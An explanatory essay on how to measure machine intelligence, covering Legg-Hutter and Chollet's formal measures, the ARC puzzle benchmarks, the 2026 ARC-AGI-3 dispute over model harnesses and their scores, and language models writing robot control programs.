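Legg and Hutter accepted this, calling their approach "unabashedly functional". The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter replied that a machine with a very high score could solve a huge range of problems, whether it used a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Their measure is still used as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

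### How developers can buy skill

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a measure that accounts for where a skill came from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that if developers know a task in advance, they can "buy" any level of skill at it, either by building in knowledge, as the Deep Blue team did, or by adding training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met along with a good action, and handle a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With unlimited practice it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling anything unlike its practice.

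Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win.

He also explained why people find such victories more impressive than they should. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could have been applied to something else. A chess program's skill may instead come from the general ability of its programmers.

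Chollet distinguished two kinds of generalization. *System-centric generalization* is success in situations that the system itself has not met. *Developer-aware generalization* is a stricter standard that treats the developers as part of the system, so it requires success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs and writes a program with rules for sorting them. The program has never seen the photographs, but the engineer has, so sorting them correctly shows only system-centric generalization.

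### Priors, experience and generalization difficulty

Chollet separates an *intelligent system* from the *skill programs* it produces, and his measure applies to the system. In AlphaZero's case, the training procedure would be the intelligent system and the finished chess network would be a skill program.

The measure uses the same notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's. *H(a)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *a*, and *H(a | b)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *a* when it can also read *b*. For one task, let *S* be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and *T* the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. *I₀* is the system before training, *Iₜ* is the system at step *t*, and *Dₜ* is the data it receives at that step. Then:

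```
priors                      P  = (H(S) − H(S | I₀)) / H(S)
experience                  E  = Σₜ (H(S | Iₜ) − H(S | Iₜ, Dₜ)) / H(S)
generalization difficulty   GD = H(S | T, I₀) / H(S)
```

Suppose *S* is 1,000 bits long, and someone who could copy freely from the untrained system would need only 200 more bits to write it. The system then started with 800 of those bits, so *P* is 0.8. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly affects *P*.

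Experience (*E*) includes only information that is both useful for the task and new to the system. Suppose the training material contains 300 useful bits. If a system absorbs them all on the first pass, *E* is 0.3. A system that absorbs only 60 bits per pass needs five passes, and each pass adds all the useful bits the system still lacked. The total is 300 + 240 + 180 + 120 + 60 = 900 bits, so *E* is 0.9 and the measure penalises the system for learning slowly.

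Generalization difficulty is the share of *S* still missing given both the best training solution and the untrained system. (Chollet describes it as the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) He illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if above 0". The test point, −0.1, should be labeled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

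If the training data cover practically everything in the test, *T* already passes and the difficulty is 0. It is also 0 if the developers have built in the solution. The two ways of buying skill therefore both bring the score to 0:

```
intelligence = average over tasks of   ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)
```

Here θ is the required level of skill, ω is the value people place on reaching it, and *p(C)* is the probability of each course of training *C* that gets the system there. Because of ω, the score depends on which tasks people care about. Chollet defended this dependence against Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents. He thinks human intelligence is itself quite specialised. For instance, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb at finding the longest.

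### Two systems with the same skill

The following values are invented. Two systems reach the same skill on one task, and every term outside the fraction is 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Score | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.0 |

An ordinary benchmark would show a tie, and a comparison of training data alone would favour A, which needed a third as much experience. B scores higher on the formal measure because it started with a quarter as much relevant knowledge.

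Giving both systems the same difficulty is a simplification that overstates A's score. If A's starting state contains 80% of the solution, at most 20% can be missing, so its generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.2. Its score is at most 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. In the full formula, built-in knowledge lowers the score by both reducing the top of the fraction and increasing the bottom.

The measure counts information from a programmer and information from data in the denominator, and the score depends on how far the system gets beyond both. This differs from simply preferring learned skills to hand-engineered ones, because B gets no credit for having learned more.

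### The ARC puzzles

Chollet did not try to calculate these quantities for real systems. Instead, he designed a test that holds some of them roughly constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle has about three examples of an input grid and the correct output, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, with red (R) and blue (B) squares in a single row:

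```
example 1     R . . B             →   . . R B
example 2     R . . . B           →   . . . R B
test          R . . . . . B .     →   ?
```

The red square slides until it touches the blue one, so the answer is `. . . . . R B .`. The rule "move red to the second-last square" also fits both examples, but it fails in the test, where blue is already on that square.

Chollet controlled priors by listing the four kinds of knowledge that the puzzles assume, taken from psychologists' theory of *core knowledge*, the ideas that people may be born with. Objects hold together and affect each other by contact, some things act towards goals, small numbers can be counted and compared, and shapes have basic geometric properties such as symmetry and being inside or outside. The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, which limits experience. Chollet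 kept 200 of the puzzles private so that they would be new to developers as well. He made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them. Every puzzle was solved by at least one of three people with high IQs.

Chollet acknowledged that generalization difficulty remained unmeasured and that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He also said that the puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts and that the list of priors might be wrong. He suggested that a better test would let people and machines ask for new inputs and try out answers, and would count how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, though not in the way he proposed.

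The winning program in a 2020 ARC competition used a shortcut. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of grid operations that its author had written by hand. The entries together solved about half. The rules allowed this approach, and Chollet himself had suggested hand-coding core knowledge as a small programming language and searching for programs in it. ARC was meant to prevent developers from coding solutions to particular puzzles, but it did not require a system to learn everything it knows.

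ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the original benchmark's grid format, core-knowledge priors and use of hidden puzzles. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and added more that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. They also tested over 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved within two attempts. Language models scored close to zero at first and have made large gains since.

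### Why nobody can compute the scores

If we find a program that does a task, we know that the shortest such program is no longer than the one we found. Proving that nothing shorter works would require knowing which of the shorter candidates ever finish running, and no general method can decide this. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue on Chollet's paper, that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of the true complexity. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem. They suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments instead, but Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is not straightforward.

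The length of a program also depends on the language, or *reference machine*, it is written for. Changing the machine changes complexities by at most a constant. Theorists often ignore this constant, but it can change Chollet's measure substantially because the measure divides one complexity by another. In Gurevich's example, a generalization difficulty of 1/100 in one language becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1, in a language whose programs are all a million bits longer. Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich accepts that one could settle on a language with little built in. But for a puzzle with a short solution, even an ordinary choice of language matters, since a language that already has a command for "slide until contact" shortens the solution to the red-square puzzle to a few bits.

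Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that universal intelligence scores can depend drastically on the choice of reference machine. They constructed machines that give most of the weight to an environment in which any departure from one chosen routine means zero reward forever. On a suitable machine, any routine a computer can follow, even "always press left", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum. Legg and Hutter had expected a switch between simple machines to matter little for very capable agents, and these machines are certainly contrived. But there is still no agreed way to choose a natural one, so whoever chooses the machine also supplies a prior. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)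 objects to the weights themselves. It welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight.

### Where pretraining belongs

Chollet's definitions count everything in the system before it starts on a task as a prior. For a language model, this includes everything it absorbed from the web, which in ordinary speech is experience. This choice affects the score. Suppose pretraining supplied 700 of the 1,000 bits needed for a puzzle and the examples supplied another 100. If pretraining counts as a prior, the generalization difficulty is at most 0.3 and the score at most 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.38. If it counts as experience, the difficulty can be as high as 1 and the score as high as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

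Chollet also wrote that systems with more built-in knowledge than such a test assumes should not take it. Read literally, this would exclude every large language model from ARC, but the organisers let them compete. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or about 88% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Hiding the test puzzles prevents systems from memorising the answers but not from practising the format, and researchers have since written programs that produce ARC-like puzzles in bulk.

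Still, pretraining and familiarity don't fully explain o3's score, because GPT-4o had also learned from an enormous amount of text and scored about 5%. Something in o3's further training or its long reasoning made a large difference, but we can't tell from an ARC score how much of that difference came from a better way of learning and how much from more relevant practice.

Gurevich doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, although he agrees that this efficiency is one sign of it. He notes that Chollet proves no theorems with his formalism, and thinks complexity theory is more useful here as inspiration than as a foundation. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant replied that anyone modeling intelligence has to specify which real phenomenon the model captures. Chollet had partly anticipated this, since he offered his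 definition as a useful guide for research and denied that it was the only valid one. It can serve as a guide even if nobody can express its quantities in bits, because an examiner can still ask what a system started with, how much practice it had and how new the test was.

### The case for counting only performance

Many researchers would define general intelligence without considering how much of a system's ability its designer supplied. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, makes "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes" the first of its six principles. It classifies systems by their performance relative to skilled adults and by the range of tasks they handle. Deep Blue, which had thousands of hand-made features, is therefore in the same category as AlphaGo, which learned to play.

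*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as matching a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It scores systems as a percentage, giving equal weight to ten areas from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The score makes no deduction for built-in knowledge, even though one of the authors, Marcus, had objected to how much DeepMind built into AlphaGo Zero. It also leaves out motor skills and touch, so better robots would not raise it. Morris and colleagues likewise treat physical tasks as a bonus rather than a requirement.

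This approach suits employers and regulators, because what a system does affects them whatever its history, and that history is often secret. If engineers add useful knowledge to a system, Chollet's measure lowers its score on the relevant tasks, even if the system becomes better at them and no worse at anything else. Chollet would answer that the system has gained skill, not intelligence, but people who want to know what AI can do now are asking about skill.

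Performance-only definitions also include learning, but only as a current ability. How the system acquired its other abilities doesn't affect its rating. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, and one of the ten areas in Hendrycks and colleagues' score is storing new long-term memories, in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got 0 out of 10.

The best reply is that a test gives only partial evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence over all computable environments, but any real test samples only a few, and the examiner has to infer performance in the rest. They made the same point about IQ tests. Unlike a person who does well, a machine might be a collection of programs written for common IQ questions, and it could then get a respectable score but be useless at anything else.

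Suppose two systems each pass 90 of 100 tasks. The first system's developers had seen 80 of the tasks, and the system passed all 80 but only 10 of the other 20. The second system's developers had seen none. On new tasks of the same kind, the first system will probably succeed about 50% of the time and the second about 90%. Predicting this difference requires knowing which tasks the developers had seen, because the total scores are the same.

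Researchers who judge systems by performance accept much of this in practice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind framework that Legg co-authored, also evaluates what a system accomplishes rather than how. But it recommends private test tasks, because a good score means little if the system has already seen the solutions. Chollet also wants the tasks to be new to the developers.

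With enough new tasks, an examiner could ignore how each system got its skills, since the first system's weakness would show up in its score. Chollet suggested that someone other than the developers invent variants of a game and measure how much practice a trained system needs to master each one. This works for games because variants are easy to make and score. Many of the chores that matter for a household robot will come up only after people have bought it, so no examiner can include them in a test. Until then, how the robot got its existing skills is some of the best evidence of how well it will handle those chores.

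## ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over scaffolding

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, introduced a benchmark of invented games, which it kept secret so that the tasks would be new to developers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark. Within six months one model had scored either 99.9% or 62.7% on it, depending on the software around the model.

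### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid, with each cell in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced.

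As in the earlier ARC puzzles, the designers assumed only core knowledge, so they left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that solved both was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

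The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 back. It uses half of those, the semi-private set, to test commercial models and the other half for its annual contest.

### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The baseline comes from roughly the middle performer among the people who finished that level (the third best of five, for example). In a game with five levels, with S₁ to S₅ as the level scores:

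```
level score = min(1.15, h / a)²
game score  = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + 3 × S₃ + 4 × S₄ + 5 × S₅) / 15
```

Suppose the human baseline for level 4 is 10 actions and the agent takes 20. The ratio is 0.5, so the level score is 0.25, and the level adds 4 × 0.25 / 15, or about 7 percentage points, to the game score. With 12 actions the level score would be 0.69, and with 100 it would be 0.01. In official runs, however, the software stops the agent at five times the baseline, here 50 actions. An unfinished level scores 0, so an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

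Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, although its printed formula allows 1.15², or 132%. A cap on each game keeps the total at or below 100%.

A score of 100% is well above what a typical person gets. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points.

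### Why the official test restricts harnesses

A language model takes in text or images and produces text, so it needs another program, called a *harness* or scaffolding, to play a game. The harness sends the model the grid, passes the model's action to the game, and determines what input the model gets on the next turn. It can be very simple, or it can include strategy advice, tools for analysing the grid and several models working together.

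The foundation wanted to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who build tools for it. At launch, the foundation's own harness offered no tools, and the harness's instructions began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The foundation also refused to list scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a harness that scores 100% on those games by replaying human players' moves.

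Developers can prepare for the format of the games even when they are hidden, by training on imitations or by writing advice into the harness. Hiding the older puzzles didn't prevent preparation either. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the right colour names for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

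The foundation's main evidence about harnesses came from an experiment before the launch. The foundation asked researchers to build general harnesses while they had access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

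*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that success on games the builders have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. The example fits that conclusion poorly, because neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games the paper names as the builders' targets. The 97.1% may therefore have come on a game the builders hadn't seen. The experiment does show that a harness can make an enormous difference on one game and none on another, and that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to win with the right harness.

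Without such help, the best model at launch, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A small network trained to predict which actions would change the picture had won a contest on preview versions of the games in the summer of 2025, with a score of 12.58%. It mostly explored until it found a solution, and the final scoring formula penalizes that kind of play.

### Two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The result puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's engineers found two likely causes of the low score in the official harness.

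Models like Sol write out private reasoning before they reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Suppose Sol presses a key, sees a red square slide to a wall, and works out that it probably has to steer the square into a hollow box. It then replies with its next action and a short note. On the next turn it sees only the grid, its past moves and its notes, so if the note left out the hollow box, it has to work out the goal again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

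OpenAI replaced both features with settings from its *API*, the interface through which other programs use its models. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, *compaction*, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

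Chollet accepted much of this in his reply, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or filled with knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided the reports include the settings and the cost, even though companies would then run the benchmark under different conditions.

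The headline's claim doesn't follow from the figures, however, because Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the official test. The foundation's documents disagree about which games are easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

### The same model with two harnesses

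The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. Neither gives the model any tools by default.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the memory | The foundation, in the same way for every company | The company that makes the model |
| What carries over between moves | Notes that the model chooses to keep | The model's private reasoning as well, in a form outsiders can't read |
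| What happens to a long history | In July, the official harness dropped the oldest messages | A summary replaces older material |

The difference between scores with the two harnesses was largest in absolute terms when the models became good at the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also invented a shorthand for each game's rules, which it used to track the state and plan ahead.

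Reasoning effort mattered much more with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. Raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum lifted its Standard score from 38.6% to 62.7%, whereas with the Provider Adapter it already scored 98.4% at medium effort. A plausible explanation is that extra thinking helps more when a model has to rebuild its understanding on every turn.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation had paid its human testers roughly $13 to $16 per game tried, plus $5 per game solved, so the score reflects efficiency only in the number of moves.

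On December 4, the foundation announced its 2026 results. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. The scores so far, by setup, are:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Official harness | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |
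| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | Semi-private | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% |
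| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

Better models account for much of the rise. With the Standard harness alone, OpenAI's score went from 62.7% in September to 70.3% in December, both far above the top score at launch, 0.5%. Skill at the older ARC puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the model Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

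### Outside engineering or ordinary memory

The case for treating retained reasoning as outside engineering starts from the foundation's original position that a general system should not need outside help with a new task. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of the skill. The Standard harness lets a model keep notes, and Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with it, which shows that the format is workable. With the Provider Adapter, each result also depends on both the model and its maker's software, and outsiders can't read the reasoning that carries over.

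On the other side, the people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from one move to the next, rather than having to start afresh each time with only their notes. OpenAI adds that it trains and sells its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing that access tests them under conditions that are rare in actual use.

The second case is stronger if the question is how well these systems can learn an unfamiliar game. Retained reasoning contains nothing about the game except what the model worked out while playing, and the same setting is useful for writing software or planning a trip. By Chollet's formal measure, the setting supplies hardly any of the solution in advance. People did write the code that stores and summarises the reasoning, but people also wrote AlphaZero's tree search, and nobody took that to mean its developers had told it how to play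 chess.

The objection about fairness between companies still holds. With the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points. In ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness, Fable has 97.72% and GPT-6.2 has 100%. Fable's 97.72% presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, since its Standard score is much lower. If so, which model ranks first depends on the harness.

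Memory also doesn't help a model that can't use it. In May, the foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general agent program, to play the public games with memory and the ability to run code. OpenClaw scored 5.2%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

### What the contest entrants built

The contest allows custom harnesses, but programs must run without internet access on limited hardware, which for ARC-AGI-3 means one graphics processor for nine hours. Entrants therefore use smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

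The company Tufa Labs won the first interim prize in June. Its program, The Duck, treats each game as a programming problem. The model writes Python, runs it, takes an action and looks at the result. It can view the board as a picture or as a grid of characters, and zoom in on regions. According to ARC Prize's account of the winners, hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and the team credited its gains to better models and to using pictures. The Duck won even though it dropped its oldest messages, a practice OpenAI had blamed for some of Sol's trouble, but a running Python session can preserve facts that would otherwise be lost with those messages.

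The runner-up, Reki, had hand-written rules that steered exploratory clicks towards small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons. These rules encode knowledge about what games tend to look like and would be useless for most other tasks. By contrast, the third-placed entry had its best run with its optional system for generating several candidate actions and having another component choose among them switched off.

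Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes his system's 75.56% score on the contest's public leaderboard to many complementary choices rather than any single one. Each agent tests guesses about a game's rules by trying a few actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that persist beyond the model's context. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, though one version used weights improved by reinforcement learning on the system's earlier attempts.

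Frieder's conclusion is compatible with Tufa's. Much of his engineering went into fitting a model with 176 billion weights onto one processor by removing parts of it and storing the rest with less precision. That took a lot of human work, but it gave the model no information about how to play.

NVIDIA researchers ran a more direct test of whether elaborate harnesses are necessary. Their earlier system, DreamTeam, used six specialised agents with 1,821 lines of instructions and a 4,690-line program that checked theories about the game against its history. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) replaced all this with one agent and 50 lines of instructions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the simpler system scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with 13.3% for the same model in the official harness. It still relies on a general, human-written framework that provides memory and a place to run code, so some of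 the engineering moved there. But that framework is also useful for other work, which the six sets of game instructions probably were not.

Perception may matter more for the contest's smaller models than for the leading ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), from another entrant, argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. This fits Tufa's experience with pictures, but the foundation had found that models like Opus 4.6 were not limited by their ability to read the grid.

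Tufa later won the final ARC-AGI-3 ranking with 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score. Faisal also reports that Alexis Fox and her co-authors took first place for papers, with a method that lets the model use code to search a complete history of its observations and actions. Fox is also the first author of the Duke team's work, which uses the same idea. The foundation had cited the Duke harness as a warning in April, and it gave the approach a prize in December. The prize is consistent with the warning because the foundation always regarded harness research as useful, but expected the best general ideas to end up inside the models, as step-by-step reasoning had.

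Researchers still used hand-written methods in the contest for static puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public test puzzles for $0.000035 each, and combining it with the 2025 winner, a neural system, gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, so the main argument for this system is its low cost.

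### Less help with Pokémon

The harnesses used to play Pokémon have changed in a similar way. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, it used a harness built by an independent engineer, Joel Zhang. The harness read map data from the game's memory, gave it to the model as text, and included special helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness.

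OpenAI mentioned this to show how odd Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score was. But the two tests differ in more than their harnesses. FireRed is a 2004 remake of a 1996 game, and the web has many guides to it, so a model's training data can cover the goal, the map and the best strategies. Without the map reader an engineer built, a model can still use what it learned from the guides players wrote.

OpenAI had a better example in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ends. Sol completed one of its randomised daily challenges, but guides to the first game could have taught it a lot. ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to exclude this kind of advantage. Sol scored 38.3% there with both settings switched on, which suggests that the official harness was only part of its problem.

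Zhang later joined a team that has the model improve its own harness. As the model plays, a component called the Refiner uses the record of play to rewrite the model's instructions, memory, skills and helper agents. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that this method was about as efficient as a hand-crafted harness on two earlier games. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games it scored 20.5%, well below the best hand-built harnesses. People wrote the Refiner but not the tools it produced for each game, so the foundation's reason for excluding game-specific harnesses applies much less to this method.

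## Language models that write robot control programs

In the approach researchers call *code as policy*, a language model controls a robot by writing explicit programs that serve as the robot's policy.

In early versions, around 2022, the model mostly combined functions that people had written for it. One function stacked a list of objects in order. If a robot stacks blocks by calling that function, its success mainly shows that the function's author knew how to stack blocks. In later systems, the model writes much more of the program itself.

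### From a camera image to a peg

Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, had Anthropic's Opus 5 control simulated robots by typing commands and writing programs on the robot's computer. In one task, an arm has to pick up a nut with a handle and fit it over a peg. Nobody tells the model where the nut is, so it proceeds roughly like this:

1. It saves an image from an overhead camera and recognises the nut and two pegs in it. It also saves the depth data, which give the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel.
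2. It writes a program that turns distances into heights, keeps everything between 0.825 and 1.3 metres, and groups neighbouring pixels into objects. The program ignores groups of fewer than 50 pixels.
3. The same program converts pixels into positions, which become targets for the arm.
4. The model enlarges the part of the image around the nut and draws a grid over it to see which way the handle points. It also repeats the measurements with a second camera.
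5. The arm moves to the handle and the gripper closes. The fingers stop 30.35 mm apart, and the model had estimated the handle's width at 30.4 mm, so the grip is probably good. An image from a camera on the wrist supports this.
6. A program lowers the nut over the peg in seven short movements and reads the force sensor after each one. A sideways force would suggest that the nut had caught on the peg.

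The calculation in the second and third steps is short:

```
height = 2.0 − d
x      = (row − 240) × d / 579.4
y      = (column − 320) × d / 579.4
```

Here *d* is the distance in metres, the camera is 2 metres up, the centre of the image is at row 240 and column 320, and 579.4 is the camera's focal length in pixels. A pixel at row 180 and column 400 with a distance of 1.15 metres therefore shows a point 0.85 metres high, at *x* = −0.12 and *y* = 0.16.

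When something goes wrong, the model writes a new program. In another task, the gripper missed a ketchup bottle and knocked it over. The model detected this from a camera image and the gap between the gripper's fingers, used depth data to determine how the bottle was lying, and planned a different grasp. The arm then placed the bottle upright in a basket.

### Removing the ready-made functions

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured how much such systems depend on functions that people supply. They tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 attempts per task at each of these levels:

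| Level | Functions supplied | Where object positions come from | What the model sees between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Ready-made steps, such as finding an object's position | The simulator, exactly | One round only |
| S2 | Ready-made steps | Camera data | One round only |
| S3 | Basic operations, with examples of their use | Camera data | One round only |
| S4 | Basic operations, without examples | Camera data | One round only |
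| M1 | Ready-made steps | Camera data | The program's output and error messages |
| M2 | Ready-made steps | Camera data | The same, plus camera images |
| M3 | Ready-made steps | Camera data | The same as M1, plus a written description of what changed |
| M4 | Basic operations, with examples | Camera data | The same as M3 |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. Crashes explain only part of the drop. At S4, no model matched the scripts that seven of the paper's authors wrote with the same basic operations. The comparison favoured the people, though, because they could test and debug their scripts beforehand, while each model had to succeed with its first program.

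Ready-made functions also limit what a program can do. With basic operations, models wrote their own backup plans. One program used a network that points to objects in images to look for a brown spill. If that failed, it searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". Fu and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge general coding agents mainly by how well they perform with basic operations, much as the ARC Prize Foundation restricts harnesses.

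Even the basic operations contain a lot of work by other people. They include the trained segmentation model SAM 3, another trained network that proposes grasps, and hand-written software that calculates joint angles. The language model's program connects these parts.

Feedback made up for many of the missing functions. Most models did better when they could read their program's output and try again (M1). Adding camera images directly (M2) lowered success, but adding a written description from a second model (M3) raised it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better with several rounds and basic operations (M4) than with one round and ready-made steps (S2).

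Fu and colleagues used these findings to build an agent called CaP-Agent0. In each round, it merges nine candidate programs into one. It also has nine general helper functions, which Gemini 3 Pro extracted from the 12 models' successful programs for the same seven tasks.

### A terminal and a manual

OpenRUA, from October 2026, gives the model much less. The model gets a terminal on the robot's computer and access to ROS 2, the standard software for reading a robot's sensors and sending it commands. It also gets a manual and six small tools for tasks such as saving a camera image or moving the gripper. None of the tools detects objects or proposes grasps. Each attempt starts without programs or notes from earlier ones.

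On the seven tasks from *CaP-X*, known as CaP-Bench, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | Human-written scripts | CaP-Agent0 | OpenRUA with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Stack two cubes | 73 | 98 | 100 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fit a nut over a peg | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Restack cubes | 47 | 89 | 100 |
| Lift a pot with two arms | 94 | 74 | 99 |
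| Pass a hammer between arms | 91 | 20 | 94 |
| Average | 82.6 | 68.3 | 99.0 |

Fu and colleagues give the human average as 88.5%, which is the average without the restacking task.

OpenRUA also succeeded in 87.0% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of household tasks with changed layouts or instructions. Across the two benchmarks, Opus 5 wrote its own programs to compute measurements from sensor data in 96.8% of 1,500 attempts. In about half, it wrote programs that used sensor readings to adjust a movement or determine when to stop.

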